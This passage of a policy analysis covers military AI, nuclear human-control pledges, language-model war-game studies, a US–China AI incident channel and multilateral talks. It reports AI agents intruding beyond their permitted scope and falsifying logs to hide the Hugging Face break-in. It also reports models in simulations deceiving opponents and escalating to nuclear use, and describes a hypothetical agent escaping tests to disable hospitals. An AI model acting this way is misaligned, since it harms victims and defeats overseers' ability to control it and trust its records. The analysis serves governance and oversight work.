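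Banning AI from the earlier steps would not necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, detection takes three minutes, assessment eight and sending the launch order seven, leaving the president seven minutes to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to three minutes raises that to 12. But the software could also shorten the president's time if the armed forces used the saved minutes to launch sooner. Neither American–Chinese pledge specifies how the saved time should be used. The 2022 paper comes closer by promising leaders enough time, but it sets no minimum.

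Bessent's phrase "major military actions" is harder to apply than "the decision to use nuclear weapons", because everyone can recognise a nuclear launch. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Defining a major action by the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the type of target would miss some of the most dangerous cases. An autonomous boat that sinks a coastguard vessel near Taiwan is one weapon and might kill a dozen people, but it could start a war. A cyber operation that disables a warning radar might kill nobody.

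A very broad definition would not work either. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop a fast missile, so navies already use defences that can fire automatically, and no navy is likely to give them up. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. Officers can exercise that judgement earlier, when they choose where to deploy a weapon and how to set its limits.

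Requiring a person to approve an action may add little protection because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew, who had little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations in the same way unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and that they should develop them before a disaster forces them to.

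How much protection human approval provides depends on the person giving it. The hypothetical warning system described earlier raised about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. With the same software and the same requirement for human approval, an officer who rejects 99% of the false alarms lets ten through for every real attack, while one who accepts 90% of them lets 900 through.

People differ in how readily they defer to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI trusted it slightly too little, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the results cannot show how a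 duty officer would behave. They do suggest that a short training course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

To correct a machine, a person needs evidence from outside it and enough time to think, as the best-known case shows. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had time to weigh the alarm against other evidence, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. An officer whose screen combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment would have had less reason to doubt the alarm.

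Designers can reduce automation bias by showing officers the evidence before the software's conclusion, keeping one sensor independent of the software, and running drills with convincing false alarms. But armed forces also want their weapons to work whenever a leader orders their use. An officer who has learned to doubt every alarm may doubt a real one, and a government that fears this will be tempted to tell its officers to trust the software.

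### Judging the safety of the whole system

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argue that requiring a person in the loop is not enough, because AI elsewhere in the nuclear command system can still raise the risk of a mistaken launch. They propose changing what governments pledge, using an approach borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. States would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch for the system as a whole, whatever technology it uses. A government could add AI if the total risk stayed below that limit. Otherwise, it would have to leave the AI out or add safeguards.

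Engineers estimate such a probability by breaking an accident into the failures that must happen together. In a simple hypothetical example, a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, a second sensor wrongly confirms one such alarm in a thousand, and a leader who receives a confirmed alarm orders a launch one time in a hundred. The annual probability of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

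Now suppose that the armed forces install one AI model to interpret data from both sensors. Whatever causes the model to misread one sensor's data may also cause it to misread the other's, so it now wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. The annual probability rises a hundredfold, to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, even though the leader still makes the decision and is no more likely to get it wrong. This added risk would not violate a pledge on human control, but it would count against a safety threshold.

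The calculation depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. No state has launched a nuclear attack by mistake since 1945, but 80 years is a short record. If the annual probability of such an attack were *p*, the chance of 80 years without one would be (1 − *p*)^80, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3.7%. The record is therefore consistent with a risk thousands of times higher than one in a million per year. A system would have to run for about three million years without an accident to show, from experience alone and with the same confidence, that its annual risk is no higher than one in a million.

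Estimates therefore have to come from models of the parts, which include only the failures that someone has thought of. The nuclear power industry shows how wrong such estimates can be. The American regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, so the benchmark would imply about two such events. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because many of the world's reactors were never subject to the American benchmark. But engineers know far more about reactors than about how an AI system will behave in its first nuclear crisis.

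Secrecy would make an international threshold even harder to implement. To convince Beijing that its risk was below the limit, Washington would have to reveal how its sensors and procedures fail, which is information an attacker could use. If a government instead just announced that it had met the threshold, its claim would be as hard to check as the Lima statement.

Saltini and Pan's approach is more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying that either is safe. An engineer may not know whether the second sensor wrongly confirms one alarm in a thousand or one in a hundred, but can still see that processing both sensors' data with one model raises that rate. A defence ministry can make this comparison in private, without a treaty or a rival's consent. Saltini and Pan propose the safety threshold as a commitment between states, but this use of it would start from the bottom up,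 with engineers looking for shared failures.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which language models play national leaders. No government is known to have given such a model authority over nuclear weapons, and the Lima statement would forbid it. The experiments matter mostly because officers may soon ask similar models for advice.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported one of the first large experiments in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries that interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack,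 and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. They scored the results on a scale from minus 2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use.

All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Several built up their forces in arms races even when the game began peacefully, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual safety training. This suggests the training helps, but the other four models had gone through it and still escalated. Because a single model played all eight countries, the experiment could not show what happens when different models face each other.

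The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar decisions, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the task. When a model simulated a team's discussion before deciding, the simulated advisers agreed with one another too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which is a serious weakness in any tool meant to predict how a particular leader will behave.

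Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

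At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Full strategic attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, and under pressure the models at most reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. The models also tried to deceive each other by signalling restraint and then attacking.

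GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but far more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. Real crises often come with deadlines, so a defence ministry that tests an AI adviser without time pressure could mistake it for cautious and approve a system that gives its worst advice in a crisis.

The 95% figure describes 20 of 21 games and doesn't estimate how often AI would cause nuclear war. That result is compatible with an underlying rate from about 76% to almost 100%, but only for the same models playing the same games. Payne's scenarios put two nuclear powers in a severe crisis from the start and offered nuclear weapons as a normal choice, and no one died if a model chose them. A model may also have treated the exercise as a story or a strategy game, in which using the most dramatic option is unremarkable. Human players also take more risks in war games than they would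 in office, so a fair comparison would need people playing Payne's games under the same rules.

These experiments still show that a model which refuses violent requests in ordinary conversation may recommend violence when it plays a head of state, and that small changes to the task can alter its advice. Developers can also use them to compare two versions of a model before an armed force relies on either. But they leave out the officer who reads the advice and decides whether to follow it. To measure that decision, researchers would have to give experienced officers AI advice that is sometimes wrong, vary how much time they have, and count how often they catch the errors.

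### What an unverifiable pledge can do

Neither Washington nor Beijing can check whether the other keeps these promises. Sullivan points out that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, and that it's harder still to discover everything an algorithm can do. A government could connect its warning system directly to its missiles with a software change that satellites would not detect.

Verification matters less when a state has little reason to cheat. An American president gains almost nothing by letting a machine decide on nuclear war while Xi keeps the decision for himself. Of the two games set out earlier, nuclear launch resembles the one in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and need only enough trust to choose it. The Lima statement adds a little of that trust and gives officials in both countries an argument against any colleague or contractor who proposes to automate the launch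 decision.

If a government fears that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, an automatic system might look like the only way to guarantee retaliation. The Lima pledge would probably not stop that government from building one, so the pledge is weakest when it is most needed. Making leaders and their communications harder to destroy would do more to remove the temptation.

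Conventional weapons are more difficult because a drone that waits for a human's approval may lose to one that doesn't. An armed force can therefore gain a real advantage by breaking Bessent's version of the promise while its rival keeps it. The first game fits this case better, and trust alone does not solve it. The broader Shenzhen understanding therefore needs verification more than the Lima statement does, but it does not yet have even an agreed text.

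A pledge can also do harm if officials treat it as a solution. A president who believes that human control is enough may see less need to pay for an independent radar or to rehearse false alarms. This risk is a reason to follow the pledge with technical work. The pledge may make that work easier to start, because engineers on both sides could discuss what human control requires without first arguing about whether they want it.

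The Lima statement probably reduces nuclear risk slightly. The Shenzhen understanding has done little so far beyond showing that American officials are willing to talk about limits on conventional forces too. The two governments could improve on both without inspections. First, they could publish the same sentence on major military actions, with examples of what counts as major. This would also show whether Xi had agreed to what Bessent described. They could then extend the Lima statement to cover the information behind a nuclear decision, as the three allies' 2022 pledge does. Beijing would probably find the second step harder, because it would raise questions about how China's early-warning system works.

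## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

A pledge of human control does not cover what officials should do after an AI system has gone wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel through which either government could warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. This commitment is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI because both governments published it, but they have not publicly explained how the channel would work.

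### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

After their Geneva meeting in May 2024, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. They had a new reason to do so in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 13 May, as President Trump's visit to Beijing began, a prominent Chinese think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. It warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to the aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

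Trump and Xi agreed during the visit that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

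Meanwhile, AI agents caused the kind of incident the talks would need to cover. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during another exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports.

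Neither incident involved China. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argues in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion involving China was not deliberate.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of trade consultations. Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

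Trump was less enthusiastic about new limits. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China did too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). An incident channel fits that position better than most safety measures because it does not restrict what anyone may build.

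The White House announced the dialogue and the channel late on 25 September, and China followed the next day. The table compares the American text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
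| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Agreement to say "super intelligence"** | Yes | No |

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The wording could affect which incidents get reported. If an old, cheap model disrupted a port, that would clearly be an "AI incident", but an official who took "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable systems might not report it. The White House appears to use the term as a new name for AI,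 so a one-sentence definition would solve the problem.

Neither text defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel, sets a deadline for a warning or describes what the recipient should do with it. The agreement was therefore top-down, although the summer's incidents had already shown officials some of the failures the channel would have to handle.

### The exchange due in November

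On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to discuss testing, human control and the channel. The Chinese government's public summary mentioned the channel but not testing or human control.

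Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, gave more detail on China's aims after speaking to people involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. Its article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, describes a plan to start by grading risks and agreeing on what counts as a serious loss of control. Negotiators would then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what should happen if a side fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice in AI governance.

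Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but officials' public statements about AI afterwards mostly concerned human control and military decisions. Five days later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) treated developers' obligations before releasing a system as a topic for later talks. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next exchange for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade consultations. Only this report gives that date, and there is no confirmation that the exchange took place or produced anything. Neither government is known to have sent a warning through the channel.

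### What a working channel needs

A warning can fail at many points between the first sign of trouble and a decision by a rival's leaders. If there are eight independent steps and each has a 90% chance of success, all eight will succeed 43% of the time (0.9^8). A secure line between the capitals would improve only some of these steps.

The first step is detecting an incident. The company that runs an agent has the best records of what it did, but the victim may notice first. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Companies in both countries can monitor agents on their own servers, but they cannot monitor copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. This gap is larger for China, whose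 leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal requirement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China while Washington moved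 more slowly.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set tighter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within an hour. But the rules mainly cover organisations whose own networks are harmed, rather than developers whose agents damage someone else's network. Both countries therefore need to require developers to report an incident once they have good reason to suspect their own model was involved, even if they cannot yet prove it.

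Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, comes next. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but victims cannot quickly tell the two apart. Both governments have agencies that trace cyberattacks, but neither likes to reveal its methods, and they have no agreed way to show each other evidence. A government should probably send a first notice before attribution is complete and state how confident it is.

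Officials also need a threshold for reporting an incident. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion from one country into the other, like those in Australia and at Hugging Face, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would give earlier warnings and many more of them. A sensible compromise would be to report any intrusion into hospitals, power, finance or military networks immediately, whatever the damage, and to put lesser cases in a regular summary.

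Each government also needs someone on duty to send and answer notices. Triolo thinks this would require dedicated technical staff, who could sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. On the American side, CAISI knows how to test models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows how to handle intrusions. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, has similar experience. Neither government has publicly said which office will run its end, or whether the duty officer may reply without asking a minister.

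The message should be short enough to translate in minutes. Qi's template, described earlier, covers most of what a duty officer would need, and the sender could add a phone number and a time for the next update. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what terms such as "contained" mean. An agent may be called "contained" because the company has shut it down, or only because nobody has seen it act for an hour. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed a dialogue on terminology as well as joint or parallel exercises, which would reveal such misunderstandings before a real incident.

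A useful warning may contain information that the other side can exploit. If Washington explains how an agent entered a Chinese network, Chinese hackers could use the same method against American networks that have the same flaw. If Beijing lists the systems that have failed, it reveals where it is weak. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The safest content is whatever helps the victim stop the damage, such as when the activity began and which internet addresses to block. A warning can leave out companies' trade secrets and most details of the model. The September texts contain no rules on any of this and no promise that the recipient will not use a warning for intelligence or in a lawsuit.

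Finally, the channel needs a route to leaders. According to Sisson, an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents. The two countries already have a leaders' hotline and military lines, and defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports. But they have announced no rule for when the incident desk should pass a technical notice to those lines. Without one, an unsure duty officer may alert a president to a minor fault or wait too long to report a serious one.

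### A hypothetical hospital shutdown

In a hypothetical case, Chinese and American warships are in a standoff near Taiwan while an American company tests an agent that is supposed to attack only simulated networks. The agent reaches the internet and disables the systems of several hospitals in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan. Doctors lose access to patient records, and some ambulances have to go elsewhere.

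Chinese investigators soon trace the activity to servers in the United States. A military planner thinks these hospitals may have been targeted in preparation for war, because they would treat wounded soldiers. The planner recommends putting missile units on alert and disabling an American logistics network. American satellites would detect the alert but not the hospital failures that caused it, so Washington might respond with an alert of its own.

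With a working channel, the company notices the agent's unexpected traffic within an hour, stops it and tells CISA, whose staff recognise that some of the addresses belong to Chinese hospitals. Without waiting for proof of what caused the failures, they send a notice that reaches the Chinese duty desk two hours after the first system went down. They include the time, the addresses and the company's emergency contact, and say they have "high confidence" that this was an accidental release. Because the hospitals are close to a military standoff, the rules also require the desk to send the notice to the White House and the Chinese leadership.

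The notice gives Chinese leaders another explanation before they settle on their first one. Technicians know what to block, so doctors can restart their systems sooner. Beijing can also check the notice, because the activity from the listed addresses should stop at the stated time and should not appear anywhere else.

All this depends on speed. If the company took as long as OpenAI did in July to recognise its own agents, the notice would arrive a week after the attack. California's normal 15-day limit would also be too long.

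Beijing might not believe a prompt notice, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message to delay a response. Suppose Chinese leaders put the probability of a deliberate attack at 40% before receiving a notice. Suppose they also think Washington would send one 80% of the time after an accident, and 40% of the time after a deliberate attack, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, a notice would lower their estimate to (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or 25%, which may not be low enough for them to cancel a military alert.

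The message is more convincing if it includes help that an attacker would not want to give, such as revealing every address it was using or helping the hospitals recover. If Chinese leaders believe that only 5% of deliberate attacks would come with such help, compared with 80% of accidents, their estimate of the probability of an attack falls to 4% when they receive it. American officials should therefore put more effort into practical help that Chinese technicians can test than into assurances about intentions.

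A channel also has a disadvantage under the same numbers. If no notice arrives, the probability of a deliberate attack rises from 40% to 67%, because silence is more likely after an attack than after an accident. But Washington may be silent because the company has not noticed anything. A channel between governments whose companies report late could therefore make a crisis worse. Beijing should be able to send the first message, asking whether an American company has lost control of an agent, and Washington should acknowledge it at once, even if it has no answer yet.

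### Agencies too weak to follow up

Running the channel requires officials who understand AI, have authority over companies and stay in their jobs. The United States has lost some of this capacity. In 2025, CISA lost about a third of its workforce, and the White House sharply cut the National Security Council staff, who would normally coordinate the agencies. In China, the harder problem may be authority. Several ministries and the cyberspace regulator share responsibility for AI, and technicians may lack the authority to reply to a warning. Chinese officers may have had the same problem after the 2001 collision.

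A channel can also go largely unused. Beijing agreed in November 2023 to restore the military contacts it had suspended over Taiwan, but according to UA.News the two sides then made only limited use of them.

Waiting for stronger agencies would leave the two countries with nothing in the meantime. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis comes. Regular contact would let officials find out which reports they can't get from companies and which questions the other side can't answer. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that each country could start by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. A few people on each side could do that now.

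The weakness of the agencies is still the most serious objection to the channel, because the presidents can't fix it by agreeing with each other. It should limit what they promise to report. A small desk can reliably pass on urgent warnings about hospitals, power, finance and military networks. If the governments promise to report every AI failure, the desk will miss many, and the other government may think each omission was deliberate.

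### Reasons to conceal an incident

Companies risk lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation when they admit that an agent has escaped. Governments risk embarrassment and may fear that a notice will reveal a secret programme or give the rival an excuse to retaliate.

A government has more reason to conceal an incident when its rival is less likely to discover it. Let *A* be the harm to the government from admitting the incident, *B* the harm if the rival discovers it after a cover-up, and *r* the probability of discovery. Concealment is worthwhile only when *rB* is less than *A*. If being caught is four times as harmful as admitting the incident, concealment is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. The channel is therefore more likely to work for a visible event such as a hospital shutdown than for an AI agent that quietly copies files.

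Governments can change both *A* and *B*. They could lower *A* by protecting companies that report quickly, much as American aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional errors. The Chinese negotiators are trying to raise *B* when they show interest in what should happen if a side fails to report. A penalty would be hard to enforce between two great powers, and a severe one might lead both to define "incident" so narrowly that they rarely had to report anything.

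Yuyuan Tantian also argues that without notices, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing. This gives each government a reason to report minor incidents too, provided the other does the same. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wants incident reporting to be mutual, and says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks the United States defined alone.

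### False and forged alarms

An incident desk will send some unnecessary warnings. Suppose American companies report 1,000 incidents in a year, ten of which seriously threaten Chinese systems. If officials pass on nine of those ten and wrongly pass on 5% of the rest, Beijing receives about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are unnecessary. Chinese staff could then start to ignore the warnings.

A needless notice does far less harm than a false missile alarm, because the right response to a notice is to check a network. The danger is that a recipient may treat every notice as an emergency. Grading notices by severity and promptly withdrawing any that prove wrong would help.

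Forgery is the greater danger. A third party could send Beijing a false American confession or block a real warning, and an AI-driven cyberattack might disrupt ordinary communications at the same time. The desks need a way to confirm each message through a separate line. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Exercises like those Xiao suggests could include forged notices, so that staff learn to check the sender before acting on the content.

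### Using the channel to bargain over chips

The teams that negotiate on trade also run the AI talks. In an analysis of the restart in May, Fudan University contrasts this with the Geneva talks, which approached AI through diplomacy, science and technology. It expects the new dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls. One advantage is that the trade teams meet often and have had a stable line of contact. But either government could offer cooperation on safety in return for concessions on chips, or suspend the incident channel when a trade dispute gets worse.

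Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, while his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote an interim rule restricting Chinese access to AI chips, according to Mint. The administration announced the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. A Chinese official who receives a warning from Bessent's team might reasonably wonder whether it is also a move in the dispute over chips.

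Cai wants AI talks limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and crisis communication. She warns against using AI security as a general justification for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Xiao also prefers narrow areas where the two countries clearly share a risk, and calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Their advice suits the incident channel, because a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful whatever the two governments decide about chips.

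Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Even so, Bessent and He could protect the channel by handing it to technical staff who take no part in trade talks. The two governments could also promise to keep it open during any dispute, including one over chips or Taiwan, and exchange a test message every week. If Beijing stopped answering the tests in protest, Washington would at least find out before it had a real warning to send.

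## Multilateral rules on military AI

The incident channel links only the United States and China, leaving out Russia and the many other countries that build or buy weapons that use AI. Since 2023 governments have tried to agree on wider rules in four settings: an American-led declaration, a series of summits, the United Nations General Assembly, and talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. None has produced a binding rule on military AI, and the United States has gone from leading some of this work to opposing much of it.

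### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. It covers weapons as well as software that advises commanders. It sets out ten measures for endorsing states, including checking that systems comply with international law, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, training operators to understand the systems' limits, testing systems throughout their lives, and keeping the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

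By late November 2024, 58 states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed the US political declaration on military AI, but China and Russia had not. China's 2021 position paper on military AI also called for human control but, unlike the declaration, urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The declaration's February 2023 version repeated the promise of human control over nuclear decisions that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, but the final version left it out.

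The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" that mainly asked governments to develop national policies and share what they learned. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

China stopped endorsing the texts once they became more specific. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that called for human control over nuclear decisions and the information behind them. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted human control only over the decisions themselves.

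In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 80 states signed recommendations that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail (Ermert 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects do not bind states, but they can set up meetings and show how much support a principle has. The table lists three votes from December 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and an earlier committee vote from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023).

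| Resolution | For–against–abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee)** | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| **Autonomous weapons, 2025** | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| **Military AI, 2025** | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| **AI in nuclear command, 2025** | 118–9–44 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |

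The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the resolution on military AI. It asked states to examine the opportunities and risks, and it set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 its delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Washington was presumably more worried about what might follow the meeting than about the meeting itself. The Dutch delegate had said that the process had no fixed endpoint.

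Russia gave more detailed reasons, recorded in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said the text promoted an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use", with criteria unknown to the laws of war. He also said it exaggerated the dangers of AI, which he argued could make weapons less prone to error. He objected to a role for campaign groups and companies, and to the weight the text gave the REAIM summits. Russia wanted to hold the discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission instead. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) praised that body's consensus rule as a way to ensure that every state's views counted, though the rule would also give Russia a veto.

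UN members discussed military AI on 15–17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative rejected any binding rules, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks.

The nuclear vote is harder to explain. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had made a similar promise in 2022. That promise covered only actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covers the whole command system. The resolution also ties its demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Either difference could explain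 their votes. A government may also prefer a promise it can interpret for itself to a demand from the Assembly.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia are among its 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Support for moving on to a treaty is broad. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

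A group of government experts had agreed in September on possible elements of an instrument but left its legal status open. The review conference, which opened on 16 November, was supposed to decide the next step. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting treaty negotiations and finishing them within a year. A clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

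*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft's wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument". Supporters kept making concessions, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft's only commitment was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

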